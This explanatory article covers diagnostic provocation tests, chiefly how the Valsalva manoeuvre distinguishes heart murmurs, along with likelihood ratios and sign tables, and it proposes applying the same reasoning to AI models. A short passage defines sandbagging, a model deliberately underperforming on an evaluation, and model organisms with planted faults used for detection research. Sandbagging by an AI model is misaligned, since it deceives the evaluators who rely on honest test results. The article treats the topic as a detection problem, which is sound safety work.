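# Provocation tests that diagnose a fault from the direction of the response, and their use on AI models

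## How one breathing manoeuvre tells heart murmurs apart

A provocation test makes a controlled change to a system and diagnoses it from how a measured response changes. Doctors have long relied on such tests, and researchers have recently begun to try the same idea on AI models, which can also look ordinary in their behaviour despite a fault. The heart is easier to start with because the reasoning from fault to response takes only a few steps, and ultrasound and pressure catheters have let people check most of them.

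A heart murmur is the sound of turbulent blood flow. A systolic murmur occurs during systole, the part of each beat when the ventricles (the heart's two pumping chambers) contract and push blood out. It can have quite different causes. The valve at the exit of the left ventricle may have stiffened and narrowed, the heart muscle may have thickened until it gets in the way of the outgoing blood, or a valve may leak. A healthy heart can also produce a systolic murmur when fever, pregnancy or anaemia speeds up the flow enough to make it noisy. These murmurs can sound much alike at rest, so the doctor asks the patient to blow hard against a closed airway and listens through the stethoscope for whether the murmur gets louder, gets softer or stays the same.

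This strain is the Valsalva manoeuvre. Hirano, Iwano and Ohara (2026), in *2026 focsused update incorporated into the Japanese society of echocardiography 2023 practice*, trace it to Antonio Maria Valsalva, who described it in 1704 as a way of forcing pus out of the ear. By their guidance, a proper strain raises the pressure inside the chest by at least 30 to 40 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure) and holds it there for at least ten seconds. Patients often need a few tries. If the effort is weak, the examiner can lay a hand on the patient's abdomen and ask the patient to push it away. The patient can also blow into a mouthpiece attached to a pressure gauge and keep the reading at 40 mmHg, as Ginghina, Beladan and colleagues (2009) describe in *Respiratory maneuvers in echocardiography*.

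### Reading a direction, reading a threshold

In the bedside version, the doctor only has to judge whether the murmur is louder or softer than it was ten seconds earlier, not measure how loud it is.

Many tests compare a result with a fixed number instead of reading its direction, and cardiologists read this same strain that way when they have an ultrasound machine. To look for a blocked outlet in a patient with thickened heart muscle, they measure the pressure difference across the outlet during the strain. Hirano and colleagues count 30 mmHg or more as positive, and give 50 mmHg as the usual threshold for treatment. A patient who went from 5 to 28 mmHg would test negative, and one who went from 29 to 31 would test positive, though the first patient's pressure difference rose much more.

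A test that relies on a threshold needs an accurate measurement and a standard effort. If the ultrasound beam is badly aligned with the flow, the machine underestimates the blood's velocity. The error in pressure is larger still because, as Ginghina and colleagues point out, the pressure difference is proportional to the square of velocity. A weak strain may also leave an obstructed patient below the threshold, at 25 mmHg. The direction of the change is less sensitive to both problems. Each patient is compared with himself, so a steady error affects both readings alike.

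Diagnosing a fault from the direction of the response requires knowing beforehand that one fault moves the response up and another moves it down. Doctors could have learned these directions by trial and error, one condition at a time. With the heart, they can also derive them, which makes the Valsalva manoeuvre a good model case.

### From the chest to the ventricle

Klabunde describes the chain of causes in *Hemodynamics of a Valsalva Maneuver*. The straining muscles squeeze the chest, and the pressure inside it becomes strongly positive. That pressure compresses the large veins that carry blood back to the heart, so less blood returns and the ventricles fill less before each beat (cardiologists call this a lower preload). The left ventricle is therefore smaller than usual. It also ejects less blood, because heart muscle contracts more weakly when less blood has stretched it, which physiologists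 call the Frank-Starling mechanism. Measurements in *Influence of the Valsalva maneuver on cardiac hemodynamics* confirm that the volume of the filled left ventricle falls significantly during the strain.

The effect reaches the left side of the heart later than the right. In *Simultaneous Beat-by-Beat Investigation of the Effects of the Valsalva Maneuver*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2013) had 30 healthy men strain at 40 mmHg for fifteen heartbeats, about ten seconds, while ultrasound recorded the filling of both ventricles at once. Filling on the right side dropped at the first beat. Filling on the left did not change at that beat, then declined gradually to its lowest point around the eleventh, roughly seven seconds into the strain. They attribute the delay to the lungs, which supply the left ventricle. The lungs lie inside the chest, under the same raised pressure, and hold a stock of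 blood that runs down only after the right side has been sending less for several beats.

So a doctor who listens only for the first two seconds hears the left heart before it has changed much. A job aid from the American Society of Echocardiography (ASE, 2026) gives the useful window as 5 to 15 seconds and attributes many poor examinations to misunderstanding of the phases.

Heart failure can leave the lungs so congested with blood that the left ventricle keeps filling almost normally throughout the strain. Blood pressure in these patients rises when the strain begins and stays up until it ends, a pattern known as the square-wave response. An unchanged murmur in such a patient may reveal little about the valve, because the strain barely changed how much the ventricle filled.

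### Three faults, three responses

In aortic stenosis, the valve between the left ventricle and the aorta, the body's main artery, is stiff and narrow. *A Hemodynamic Technic for the Detection of Hypertrophic Subaortic Stenosis* (1961) distinguishes the two kinds of obstruction by whether the opening changes size: a narrowed valve has a constant opening, however hard the ventricle contracts, whereas thickened muscle narrows the opening as it contracts. With a constant opening, less blood per beat means that the blood flows more slowly, which reduces turbulence and softens the murmur.

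The same dependence on flow can also hide how severely a heart valve is narrowed. *Stress echocardiography in valvular heart disease* describes patients with a weak left ventricle whose valve opening is under 1.0 cm², which is severe, but whose average pressure difference across the valve is under 40 mmHg. The valve is severely narrowed, but too little blood flows through it to produce a large pressure difference.

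Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy thickens the heart muscle, often most of all in the septum, the wall between the two ventricles. The thick septum narrows the channel through which blood leaves the left ventricle. A leaflet of the mitral valve, the ventricle's inlet valve, lies on the other side of that channel. Early in each contraction the flow sweeps the leaflet towards the septum, according to the *Austrian consensus statement on the diagnosis and management of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, and where the two come close or touch they block the exit. *Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, a recent review, explains that lower filling makes the obstruction worse because a ventricle that holds less blood has less room between the leaflet and the septum. So the murmur gets louder during the strain even though less blood is passing.

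*The hemodynamic effect of the Valsalva maneuver in muscular stenosis* (Summa, Westura and Marcus, 1964) reports early measurements from one patient with this kind of obstruction, who was studied through catheters on four occasions. At rest, the pressure difference was 10 to 20 mmHg and the effective opening was 2 to 4 cm². During the strain, the volume of blood per beat fell by 69%, the calculated opening shrank to 0.2 cm², and the pressure difference rose to 95 mmHg. The pressure difference fell back quickly when the patient stopped straining. Two other people performed the same strain, one with normal blood pressure and one whose ventricle had thickened because of high blood pressure, and neither developed any pressure difference. The comparison group is tiny, but including the second person was useful because it showed that thick muscle alone did not produce the response.

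Mitral valve prolapse can be recognised by the timing of its sounds as well as their loudness. The valve's leaflets are too floppy for the space they have to close, and partway through the contraction they bulge backwards into the left atrium, the chamber behind them. Doctors hear a click at that moment, often followed by the murmur of a leak. The leaflets and the cords that tether them stay the same length while the ventricle shrinks around them, so the bulge begins once the ventricle is small enough. If the ventricle is smaller at the start of the beat, it reaches that size sooner and the click comes earlier.

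The murmur of prolapse usually gets louder as well, but this prediction is less reliable. Honda, Yamano and Kawasaki (2022), in *Unusual Change in Murmurs in a Case of Mitral Valve Prolapse*, describe a 61-year-old man whose heart was filling less than it had at his first visit three years earlier. His murmur began about a tenth of a second earlier, as expected, but it was softer. This is only one case, and the change was not caused by straining, but it suggests that the size of the ventricle predicts the murmur's timing more reliably than its loudness.

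Innocent murmurs, which occur in healthy hearts, respond to the manoeuvre like the murmur of aortic stenosis because they come from flow through an opening of normal, constant size. Teaching material from FIU's medical school therefore gives the rule that a murmur is never innocent if it becomes more prominent when less blood returns to the heart.

### Letting go

When the patient breathes out, the pressure on the veins disappears and the blood held back outside the chest flows in. Blood pressure drops further for a second or two because the pressure on the aorta has gone too. Then the ventricles overfill. In the men Wang and colleagues measured, left-sided filling peaked about seven beats after the release, at 15.8% above its resting value.

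The directions reverse on release. MSD Manuals' *Maneuvers That Aid in Diagnosis of Murmurs* lists aortic stenosis among the murmurs that get louder, while Hirano and colleagues note that the murmur of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy fades or even vanishes. The online textbook Empendium describes the same pattern for both, and adds that the click of a prolapse comes later when the ventricle is fuller.

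| Cause of the murmur | What the strain changes | During the strain | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | Less flow, same opening | Softer | Louder |
| Obstruction in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | Less flow, much smaller opening | Louder | Softer or absent |
| Mitral valve prolapse | Smaller ventricle | Click earlier, murmur usually louder | Click later |
| Fast flow in a healthy heart | Less flow, same opening | Softer | Usually louder |

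This gives the doctor a second prediction to check without requiring anything more from the patient. If a murmur changed during the strain only by chance, there is no particular reason to expect it to change back. But a doctor who loses track of the phase will swap the first two rows of the table.

Reversal doesn't rule out every false reading. Lungs full of air muffle the heart, which is why the Japanese guidance recommends shallow breathing when the purpose is to hear a murmur. If a patient takes a very deep breath before straining, the murmur will sound softer during the strain and louder afterwards, just as in aortic stenosis. Timing should help distinguish the two, because muffling ought to end as soon as the air is out, whereas murmurs from the left side of the heart take five or six beats after the release to return to their original level, and those from the right side only one or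 two.

### Why the sign comes out as it does

Two short formulas account for the difference between the first two rows. The first says that whatever volume of blood passes through an opening each second equals the opening's area times the blood's velocity. *Stroke Volume Monitoring* explains the consequence: along a single channel, blood has to speed up wherever the channel narrows. Rearranged,

velocity = flow / area.

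The second formula links velocity to pressure. Blood that speeds up gains energy of motion and loses pressure, by the Bernoulli principle. The full equation also has terms for friction, inertia and gravity, but *Continuous-wave Doppler interrogation in valvular heart disease* describes these as minor across heart valves, and clinicians drop them. That leaves the version that *Aortic Valve Stenosis* gives for clinical use:

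pressure drop ≈ 4 × velocity²,

with velocity in metres per second and the pressure drop in mmHg. The 4 is only half the density of blood, converted into those units.

As an invented example, suppose that at rest 300 mL of blood per second passes through an opening of 1 cm². The blood's velocity is then 3 metres per second, and the pressure drop is 36 mmHg. Suppose also that the strain cuts the flow by 20%.

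| Invented case | Flow (mL/s) | Opening (cm²) | Velocity (m/s) | Pressure drop (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 300 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 36 |
| Strain, opening fixed | 240 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 23 |
| Strain, opening shrinks by 40% | 240 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 64 |

If flow falls by 20% through a fixed opening, the pressure drop falls by 36%. If the opening also shrinks by 40%, the pressure drop rises by 78%. In general, the pressure drop rises when the area shrinks by a larger proportion than the flow, and falls when it shrinks by a smaller one. If both shrink by 20%, the velocity stays at 3 metres per second and the pressure drop is unchanged.

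The rule does not depend on the resting values, or on the 4. Any formula in which the pressure drop increases with velocity would give the same signs, so the simplifications in the Bernoulli equation can spoil the size of a prediction without touching its direction. In Summa and colleagues' patient the opening shrank by at least 90% against a 69% fall in the volume per beat, so the rule gives a rise, and a rise is what they measured. (The opening was not something they could see. They worked it out, so this is more a consistency check than a separate piece of evidence.)

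The prediction for a stiff valve is safer than the one for a movable obstruction. A stiff valve's area does not shrink, so any fall in flow lowers the pressure drop. With a movable obstruction, the pressure drop rises only if the opening shrinks enough. If it shrank by only 10% in the example, the pressure drop would fall by 21% and the patient would look like a case of aortic stenosis. Some obstructions do not appear during the strain, and Hirano and colleagues recommend trying exercise or standing up next when the suspicion is strong.

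The derivation is sound as far as the pressure drop, but it does not cover the loudness of the murmur, which only roughly tracks that drop. Stefadouros, Mucha and Fran (1976), in *Paradoxic response of the murmur of idiopathic hypertrophic subaortic stenosis*, report a patient with severe, well-documented obstruction whose murmur became softer during the strain, and they warn against ruling out the disease on such a response. One possible reason is that the strain can reduce the flow so much that even a fast jet is too thin to make much noise. No single manoeuvre is completely accurate, as *Bedside diagnosis of systolic murmurs* concludes, so in practice doctors combine several.

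### Terms for AI models and for test results

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. People now use language models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, often hundreds of billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, a bit like the anatomy of a heart, while the activations change with every input, as blood flow changes from beat to beat. A deployed model is one that people are using, not one that exists only for research.

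Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model that sandbags and a model that lacks the ability can get the same low score, much as two different lesions can sound alike in a patient at rest. A stress probe is one controlled change that a tester makes to an AI model, such as an edit to its input or random noise in its weights. Before the test, the tester states the expected response, which is the direction in which the measured response should move if a given fault is present. The main difficulty is justifying that prediction, because nobody has an equivalent of the two formulas above for a language model. Researchers can partly address this with model organisms, which are models that they have deliberately given a known fault so that they can check whether a detection method finds it.

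Three measures describe how well any of these tests performs. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the fault that test positive. Specificity is the share of cases without the fault that test negative. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is with the fault than without it. Multiplying the odds of the fault before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a murmur gets louder in 80 of 100 patients with an obstruction and in 10 of 100 without. The sensitivity is 80%, the specificity is 90%, and the likelihood ratio of a louder murmur is 8. If a patient's odds of obstruction were 1 to 4 before the strain and the murmur gets louder, the odds become 2 to 1.

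## What happened when the bedside manoeuvres were tested

Doctors had used these manoeuvres for decades when Lembo and colleagues noted, in *Bedside diagnosis of systolic murmurs* (1988), that nobody had objectively assessed their accuracy. The team then compared all the standard manoeuvres in 50 patients with documented systolic murmurs.

The University of Washington's teaching page *Evidence Base* describes the set-up. The patients were aged 6 to 85, with an average age of 45. Two cardiologists independently examined each patient from behind a partition, while another examiner told the patient what to do and made sure they did it. The partition presumably kept the cardiologists from guessing the diagnosis from a scar or breathlessness, so they had to judge by the sound.

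Besides the Valsalva strain, the study covered other ways of changing the circulation. Breathing in draws more blood into the right side of the heart. Standing up from a squat leaves blood in the legs, so the ventricles fill less, while squatting down or raising the legs returns blood to the heart. Squeezing hard with the hand or inflating cuffs around the arms for a few seconds (arterial occlusion) raises the pressure that the left ventricle has to pump against. Amyl nitrite, an inhaled drug, relaxes the arteries and lowers that pressure.

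| Manoeuvre and change in the murmur | Fault it points to | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ratio if the change occurs | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing in, louder | Any on the right side of the heart | 100% | 88% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Valsalva strain, louder | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 65% | 96% | 16 | 0.36 |
| Squatting to standing, louder | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 95% | 84% | 5.9 | 0.06 |
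| Standing to squatting, softer | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 95% | 85% | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| Leg raising, softer | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 85% | 91% | 9.4 | 0.16 |
| Handgrip, softer | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 85% | 75% | 3.4 | 0.20 |
| Handgrip, louder | Mitral regurgitation or ventricular septal defect | 68% | 92% | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Arterial occlusion, louder | Mitral regurgitation or ventricular septal defect | 78% | 100% | No false positives | 0.22 |
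| Amyl nitrite, softer | Mitral regurgitation or ventricular septal defect | 80% | 90% | 8.0 | 0.22 |

The percentages are those of Lembo and colleagues, and the likelihood ratios follow from them. When the murmur changes as expected, the ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of false positives, which for the Valsalva strain is 65 / 4, or about 16. When it does not, the ratio is the share of missed cases divided by the specificity, which is 35 / 96, or 0.36. (The University of Washington table has 10.63 for leg raising, but 85 / 9 is 9.4.)

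A murmur that gets louder during the strain is therefore strong evidence for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, but one that does not get louder is only weak evidence against it. Standing up from a squat produces more false alarms than the strain, but if the murmur does not get louder on standing, the disease is unlikely.

### From a louder murmur to a probability

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and the murmur gets louder during the strain. That finding multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 16, giving about 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%.

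Of 1,000 such patients, 100 would have the disease, and the murmur would get louder in 65 of them. It would also get louder in 36 (4%) of the 900 without the disease. So 65 of the 101 patients with a louder murmur would have the disease, compared with 35 (about 4%) of the 899 whose murmur did not get louder.

The 64% figure is uncertain because the ratio is high mainly due to the 4% false-positive rate, which in a study of 50 people can hardly represent more than two patients. If the true rate were 8%, the ratio would fall to 8 and the probability to 47%. A teaching question in the American College of Physicians' *Update your Knowledge with MKSAP 19 Q&A* uses a ratio of 14, which gives a probability of 61%.

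The starting probability matters as much. In *Echocardiography in the evaluation of systolic murmurs of unknown cause* (2000), cardiologists examined 100 consecutive adults who had come to them with an unexplained murmur, and three had the obstructive form of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. If the murmur gets louder when such a patient strains, the probability of that diagnosis rises from 3% to only about 33%, so the patient still probably has something else.

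### Adding a second manoeuvre

The odds can be multiplied again for a second manoeuvre only if its result can't be predicted from the result of the first, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. That is hard to believe here, since both manoeuvres work largely by reducing how much the left ventricle fills. If it were true, a murmur that also got louder when the patient stood up from a squat would raise the odds from 1.8 to 1 to nearly 11 to 1 (1.8 × 5.9), or 91%.

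False positives are the main problem. A table in Skyscape's *Effects of Physiologic and Pharmacologic Interventions on the Intensity of Heart Murmurs* lists hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and mitral valve prolapse as two exceptions to the rule that murmurs soften on standing. The murmur of prolapse usually gets louder during the strain too, so a patient with prolapse who gives a false positive for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy on standing is likely to give another during the strain.

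How much this matters depends on how the patients whose murmurs got louder during the strain respond to standing. Standing should make the murmur louder in about 62 of the 65 who have the disease, so the open question is how many of the 36 without it also get a louder murmur.

| Assumption about the 36 false positives | Louder again on standing | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| The two manoeuvres err independently | 6 | 91% |
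| Half of them respond again | 18 | 77% |
| All of them respond again | 36 | 63% |

In the last row, the second manoeuvre adds nothing. Determining which row is right would require counting how often both manoeuvres give the wrong result in the same patient, because their separate accuracies are not enough.

Recent measurements do show how far the two overlap in patients who have the disease. Möbius-Winkler, Hagendorff and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of different exercise modalities on the maximal left ventricular outflow*, measured the pressure difference across the outlet in 20 people with obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy during a series of manoeuvres. It averaged 39 mmHg at rest, 99 during the strain and 120 after repeated squats. Nine of the patients had less than 30 mmHg at rest. Six of them reached 50 mmHg or more with the strain, and the same six and two others did so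 with squats. These squats continued until the patient was exhausted, so they were more strenuous than the single movement of 1988. Everyone in the study had the disease, so it cannot show how often the false alarms coincide.

The two extra patients suggest that standing up may well add more when the strain test is negative than when it is positive, because standing does not depend on how hard the patient blows.

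A manoeuvre that works by a different route should share fewer errors with the strain. Handgrip is the obvious candidate because it raises the pressure the ventricle pumps against and leaves filling much the same, but the evidence on it is mixed. The murmur softened in 85% of the hypertrophic cases in 1988, but Möbius-Winkler and colleagues found no significant change in the pressure difference when patients squeezed at 30% or 50% of full strength. The patients may not have squeezed hard enough, since the Skyscape table lists the murmur as softening with a grip near the maximum. It may also be that loudness only roughly follows the pressure difference.

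### Faults that respond alike

Mitral regurgitation is a leak backwards through the mitral valve, and a ventricular septal defect is a hole in the wall between the two ventricles. In the 1988 study, their murmurs changed in the same direction with every manoeuvre, because in both conditions blood escapes from the left ventricle through a second exit, and more escapes when the arteries resist more. Handgrip and arm cuffs make both murmurs louder, and amyl nitrite makes both softer.

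The two faults would have identical rows in a table of faults against manoeuvres, with up, down or no change in each cell. Repeating the tests cannot separate them, however accurate each test is. The doctor has to find a manoeuvre that affects them differently or another kind of evidence.

Aortic stenosis was difficult to diagnose for a different reason. Its murmur softens during the strain, as the physics predicts, but so do most other murmurs, so this response does little to distinguish it from rival faults. No single manoeuvre picked it out, and Lembo and colleagues concluded that doctors could diagnose it only by exclusion.

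Exclusion works only if the true cause is on the doctor's list, and it can go wrong when a test used to rule out the other causes misses a case. If the strain misses a case of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the patient may be diagnosed with aortic stenosis by default.

Doctors can often recognise aortic stenosis without a provocation test. Etchells, Bell and Robb (1997), in *Does This Patient Have an Abnormal Systolic Murmur?*, reviewed the evidence on ordinary signs that help with the diagnosis. A slowly rising pulse in the neck had likelihood ratios from 2.8 to 130 in different studies. If the murmur does not carry to the right side of the neck, the odds of aortic stenosis fall to between a tenth and a twentieth of what they were. McGee (2010), in *Etiology and diagnosis of systolic murmurs in adults*, examined 376 hospital patients himself and compared his findings with ultrasound. The absence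 of the second heart sound, which the valves make when they close at the end of the contraction, had a likelihood ratio of 12.7 for aortic valve disease. But many people with significant disease lacked the classic signs, and no examination reliably separated severe aortic stenosis from milder cases.

The Valsalva strain also missed 35% of the patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, some of whom may have had no obstruction to provoke. *The Evolving Landscape of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (Parodi, Baù and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly a third of people with the disease have an obstruction at rest, another third develop one only when provoked, most often by exercise, and the remaining third never develop one. Strictly speaking, the strain tests for obstruction, so its sensitivity for the disease depends on how many of the patients in a study never develop one.

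### Ordinary listeners and mixed lesions

The doctors behind the partition were cardiologists, as were the examiners in most of the studies that Etchells and colleagues reviewed. Etchells and colleagues called for studies of other doctors. Relias Media's *Regular Rate and Rhythm, with No Murmurs, Rubs, or Gallops* summarises a 1997 experiment that gave some reason to worry about those doctors' skill even then. In it, 453 doctors in training and 88 medical students listened to tapes of 12 abnormal heart sounds and identified about two and a half of them on average.

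Doctors also disagree about whether there is a murmur at all. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, a score that is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Etchells and colleagues found values between 0.30 and 0.48 in clinical settings. If two doctors each heard a murmur in half of their patients, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that they agreed on 70% of patients, compared with 50% by chance.

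How well listeners agree depends a good deal on the conditions. In *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds in an unselected cohort*, two people graded the same recordings and reached a kappa of 0.717. A recording can be replayed, and both listeners hear the same heartbeats from the same spot on the chest. Neither set of figures measures agreement on whether a murmur has changed, which is the judgement a provocation test needs. That judgement could be easier, because the doctor compares two sounds a few seconds apart, or harder, because the patient is straining.

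In the largest study of general practitioners, *Heart murmurs in the general population* (Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), doctors classified heart sound recordings from 2,082 Norwegian adults aged 40 or over without seeing the ultrasound results. They heard a murmur in all 45 people with aortic stenosis, but in only 29% of those with moderate or severe mitral regurgitation. Of 392 people with significant valve disease of any kind, 253 had no audible murmur, so there was nothing for a manoeuvre to make louder or softer. Doctors in an ordinary surgery may miss more murmurs, since two doctors did most of the listening in the study and became very practised at it, with more than 8,000 recordings between them. But doctors in a surgery can also move the stethoscope or ask the patient to lean forward, which those in the study could not.

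All this assumes that each patient has one fault, and many have several. Of the 392 Norwegians with significant valve disease, 79 had more than one kind. In *Echocardiography in the evaluation of systolic murmurs of unknown cause*, 35% of the referred patients with a diseased heart had more than one abnormality. The cardiologists in that study worked without the patient's history, an electrocardiogram or an X-ray. They detected 88% of cases of isolated mitral regurgitation and 71% of aortic stenosis, but only 55% of combined aortic and mitral disease. They completely missed significant heart disease in only two patients, so they had much more trouble identifying the fault than noticing that there was one.

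Mixed lesions are a particular problem for a test that relies on the direction of the response. If a patient has both a stiff aortic valve and a muscular obstruction, the strain should soften the murmur from the valve and strengthen the one from the obstruction. The doctor hears the two together, so the combined sound could get louder, get softer or stay the same. To interpret it, the doctor would need to know the size of each response as well as its direction, and the size is much harder to predict from the physiology.

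### What ultrasound changed

Sensitivity and specificity can only be measured against a reference standard, a separate and more trustworthy way of finding out who has the fault. For murmurs, the standard is now echocardiography (ultrasound imaging of the heart), which shows a leaking valve or a thickened wall directly. The Norwegian researchers used it to identify the 253 people with silent disease.

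The reference standard is less independent for obstruction that comes and goes, because cardiologists define such obstruction by the pressure difference they can provoke. The number of patients counted as obstructed therefore depends on the strength of the provocation. In *Standardized Goal-Directed Valsalva Maneuver for Assessment of Inducible Left Ventricular Outflow Tract* (2018), 52 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy strained first without guidance and then with a pressure gauge to guide them. The unguided strain moved 16.6% of patients into the obstructive category, the guided strain moved 38%, and exercise moved 50%.

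Even the guided strain misses obstructions in many patients. In a 2026 ASE conference abstract, Kong and colleagues reported testing 314 patients who had no significant obstruction at rest. The standard 40 mmHg strain revealed a significant obstruction in 43 of them. When the patients blew as hard as they could, another 37 showed one. Those 37 tended to have thinner heart walls and a wider gap between the valve leaflet and the septum, so they were the milder cases. The maximal strain identified 48 patients whose treatment needed changing, compared with 31 for the standard strain. All 314 patients had the disease, so the study does not show how often a maximal strain would give a positive result in someone without it.

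Current guidelines still use the strain, but largely replace the stethoscope with ultrasound to measure the response. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the American guideline (ACC, 2024) recommends an ultrasound scan for everyone under evaluation for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. If the pressure difference at rest is below 50 mmHg, the cardiologist should try to provoke a higher one with a manoeuvre such as Valsalva, then with exercise if that fails. Hirano and colleagues accept that a louder murmur strongly suggests obstruction or prolapse, but warn that the sensitivity is low.

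The reading also guides treatment with mavacamten, a drug that relieves the obstruction by weakening the heart's contraction. Patients on it need regular scans. According to HCPLive (2025), American regulators lengthened the interval between scans from 12 weeks to six months for patients on a steady dose whose hearts still pump well, if the pressure difference during a Valsalva strain stays below 30 mmHg or the dose is not being raised.

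*Update on left ventricular outflow tract obstruction* notes that older patients may have trouble following the instructions for the strain, and that sitting up is enough to reveal the obstruction in some of them. It also describes people who fainted repeatedly just after exercise but whose scans showed no significant obstruction at rest or during the strain. Hirano and colleagues rule out the strain for anyone who has severe aortic stenosis with symptoms, or whose muscular obstruction already produces a pressure difference above 90 mmHg.

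## Naming the suspected faults and predicting each one's response

A doctor who hears a heart murmur already knows the possible causes and roughly how the murmur from each would change when the patient strains, but someone testing an unfamiliar kind of system has to work out both. The tester lists the faults that could explain the symptom, chooses some controlled changes to use as probes, and predicts whether each probe would move the measured response up, down or not at all under each fault. These predictions form a sign table, with a row for each fault and a column for each probe.

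The tester should fill in the table before touching the system, because people can explain almost any result once they have seen it. Predicting a result by luck is harder, especially across a whole row. If the three readings were equally common, a guess would match one cell a third of the time and a row of four cells once in 81 tries.

The table also needs a row for a system with no fault. Otherwise the tester may mistake a response that every healthy system gives for evidence of a fault.

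### Which faults a table can separate

A table can separate two faults only if their rows differ in at least one column. In the 1988 study, the rows for mitral regurgitation and ventricular septal defect were identical, so the table could not separate them.

The number of probes therefore limits how many faults can be distinguished. One probe with three possible readings sorts systems into at most three groups, two probes into nine, and *m* probes into 3^*m*. Healthy systems occupy one of these groups, so three probes can distinguish at most 26 faults from health and from each other.

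Real tables fall well short of this limit. A column with the same sign in every row does not help tell the faults apart. Some readings will also be wrong, and a tester can reach the right diagnosis despite one wrong reading only if every pair of rows differs in at least three columns. Four probes give 81 patterns, but at most nine rows can be that far apart, because each row accounts for nine patterns, its own and the eight that differ from it in a single cell.

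Faults that occur together need their own rows. Ten faults can combine in 1,024 ways, counting the case with none, and giving each combination its own pattern would take at least seven probes. The tester cannot always work out the row for a combination from the rows for single faults, for example when a patient has both a stiff valve and a muscular obstruction.

A cell may also need more than one sign, because a fault does not always produce the same response. The table then separates two faults reliably only if their cells in at least one column have no sign in common.

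### Three ways to fill in a cell

The tester can derive the expected response from how the system works, as cardiologists can for a stiff valve. If nobody understands the mechanism well enough, the tester can observe the response in cases that another method has confirmed. The tester can also create the fault in a system and measure the response. Doctors are mostly limited to animals for this, but AI researchers can train model organisms, which are models deliberately given the fault. However, a model with a planted fault may not respond like one whose fault arose on its own.

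A test for muscle weakness shows how to derive the expected response from a suspected fault. A nerve impulse normally lets calcium into the nerve ending, which then releases acetylcholine, the chemical that makes the muscle fibre fire. In myasthenia gravis, the immune system usually attacks the muscle's acetylcholine receptors. In Lambert-Eaton syndrome, it attacks the calcium channels, so the nerve ending releases too little acetylcholine. To test for either disease, a doctor gives the nerve a series of small electric shocks and measures the muscle's electrical response.

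| Fault | Slow shocks (2 to 5 per second) | Brief hard exercise | Fast shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | Little change | Little change |
| Myasthenia gravis | Down | Little change or a small recovery | Little change |
| Lambert-Eaton syndrome | Down | Sharply up | Sharply up |

Slow shocks can reveal a fault between nerve and muscle, but they cannot show which of the two diseases is causing it. Exercise and fast shocks distinguish the diseases because they make calcium build up in the nerve ending, which makes up for the blocked channels in one of them.

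*Decrement on Low-Frequency Repetitive Nerve Stimulation Is Not Synonymous With Myasthenia Gravis* (Aurangzeb, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early forties whose legs had been weakening for two months. During slow shocks, her response fell by 19% between the first shock and the fourth, which suggested myasthenia. In the same session, ten seconds of exercise had nearly doubled the response, from 3.3 to 6.2 millivolts. Her symptoms did not fit myasthenia well, so the doctors called her back. This time exercise raised the response from 3.6 to 10.0 millivolts, and a blood test then found antibodies against the calcium channels.

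Published accuracy figures can hide this kind of confusion. In *Detecting myasthenia gravis as a cause of unclear dysphagia* (2021), the shocks gave a positive result in 26 of 51 patients with myasthenia and in none of 49 comparison patients, a specificity of 100%. But Lambert-Eaton syndrome is rare, and probably none of the 49 had it, so the figure is little evidence that the test can tell the two diseases apart.

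In the same study, the slow-shock test missed nearly half of the patients with myasthenia. A review, *Neuroinflammation* (2026), puts the test's sensitivity at 60 to 80% when the disease is widespread and 40 to 50% when it affects only the eyes. So the cell for myasthenia and slow shocks should read "down or no change".

### Directions known from patients

In Zollinger-Ellison syndrome, a tumour called a gastrinoma releases gastrin, the hormone that makes the stomach produce acid. Almost all patients have too much gastrin in their blood, but so do many other people. *Current Medical Controversies in Zollinger–Ellison Syndrome* (Jensen, Ramos-Alvarez and Norton, 2025) reports raised gastrin in 80 to 100% of people whose stomach acid is strongly suppressed by proton pump inhibitors, common heartburn drugs.

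Doctors can separate the two groups with an injection of secretin, a gut hormone. Secretin normally inhibits the release of gastrin, according to *The Role of Gasotransmitters in Gut Peptide Actions*, but in patients with a gastrinoma it makes gastrin rise. Doctors learned this from patients, and someone who knew only how a healthy stomach works would probably have predicted a fall, or no change if the tumour did not respond to secretin.

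*Functioning pancreatic neuroendocrine neoplasms* (2026) gives the procedure. The doctor injects the secretin into a vein, takes six blood samples over the next half hour, and counts a rise of more than 120 picograms per millilitre as positive. Jensen and colleagues trace this threshold to a study that drew on more than 500 patients and found 94% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

A predicted response based on observation may not hold under other conditions. Most studies have concluded that the secretin test is unreliable in patients who are still taking proton pump inhibitors. Jensen and colleagues cite a recent study that found no errors in such patients, but its 28 patients are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. Stopping the drug first can be dangerous, because patients with the tumour may develop severe complications from the acid. Many hospitals cannot readily get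 secretin, and doctors now seldom use the test.

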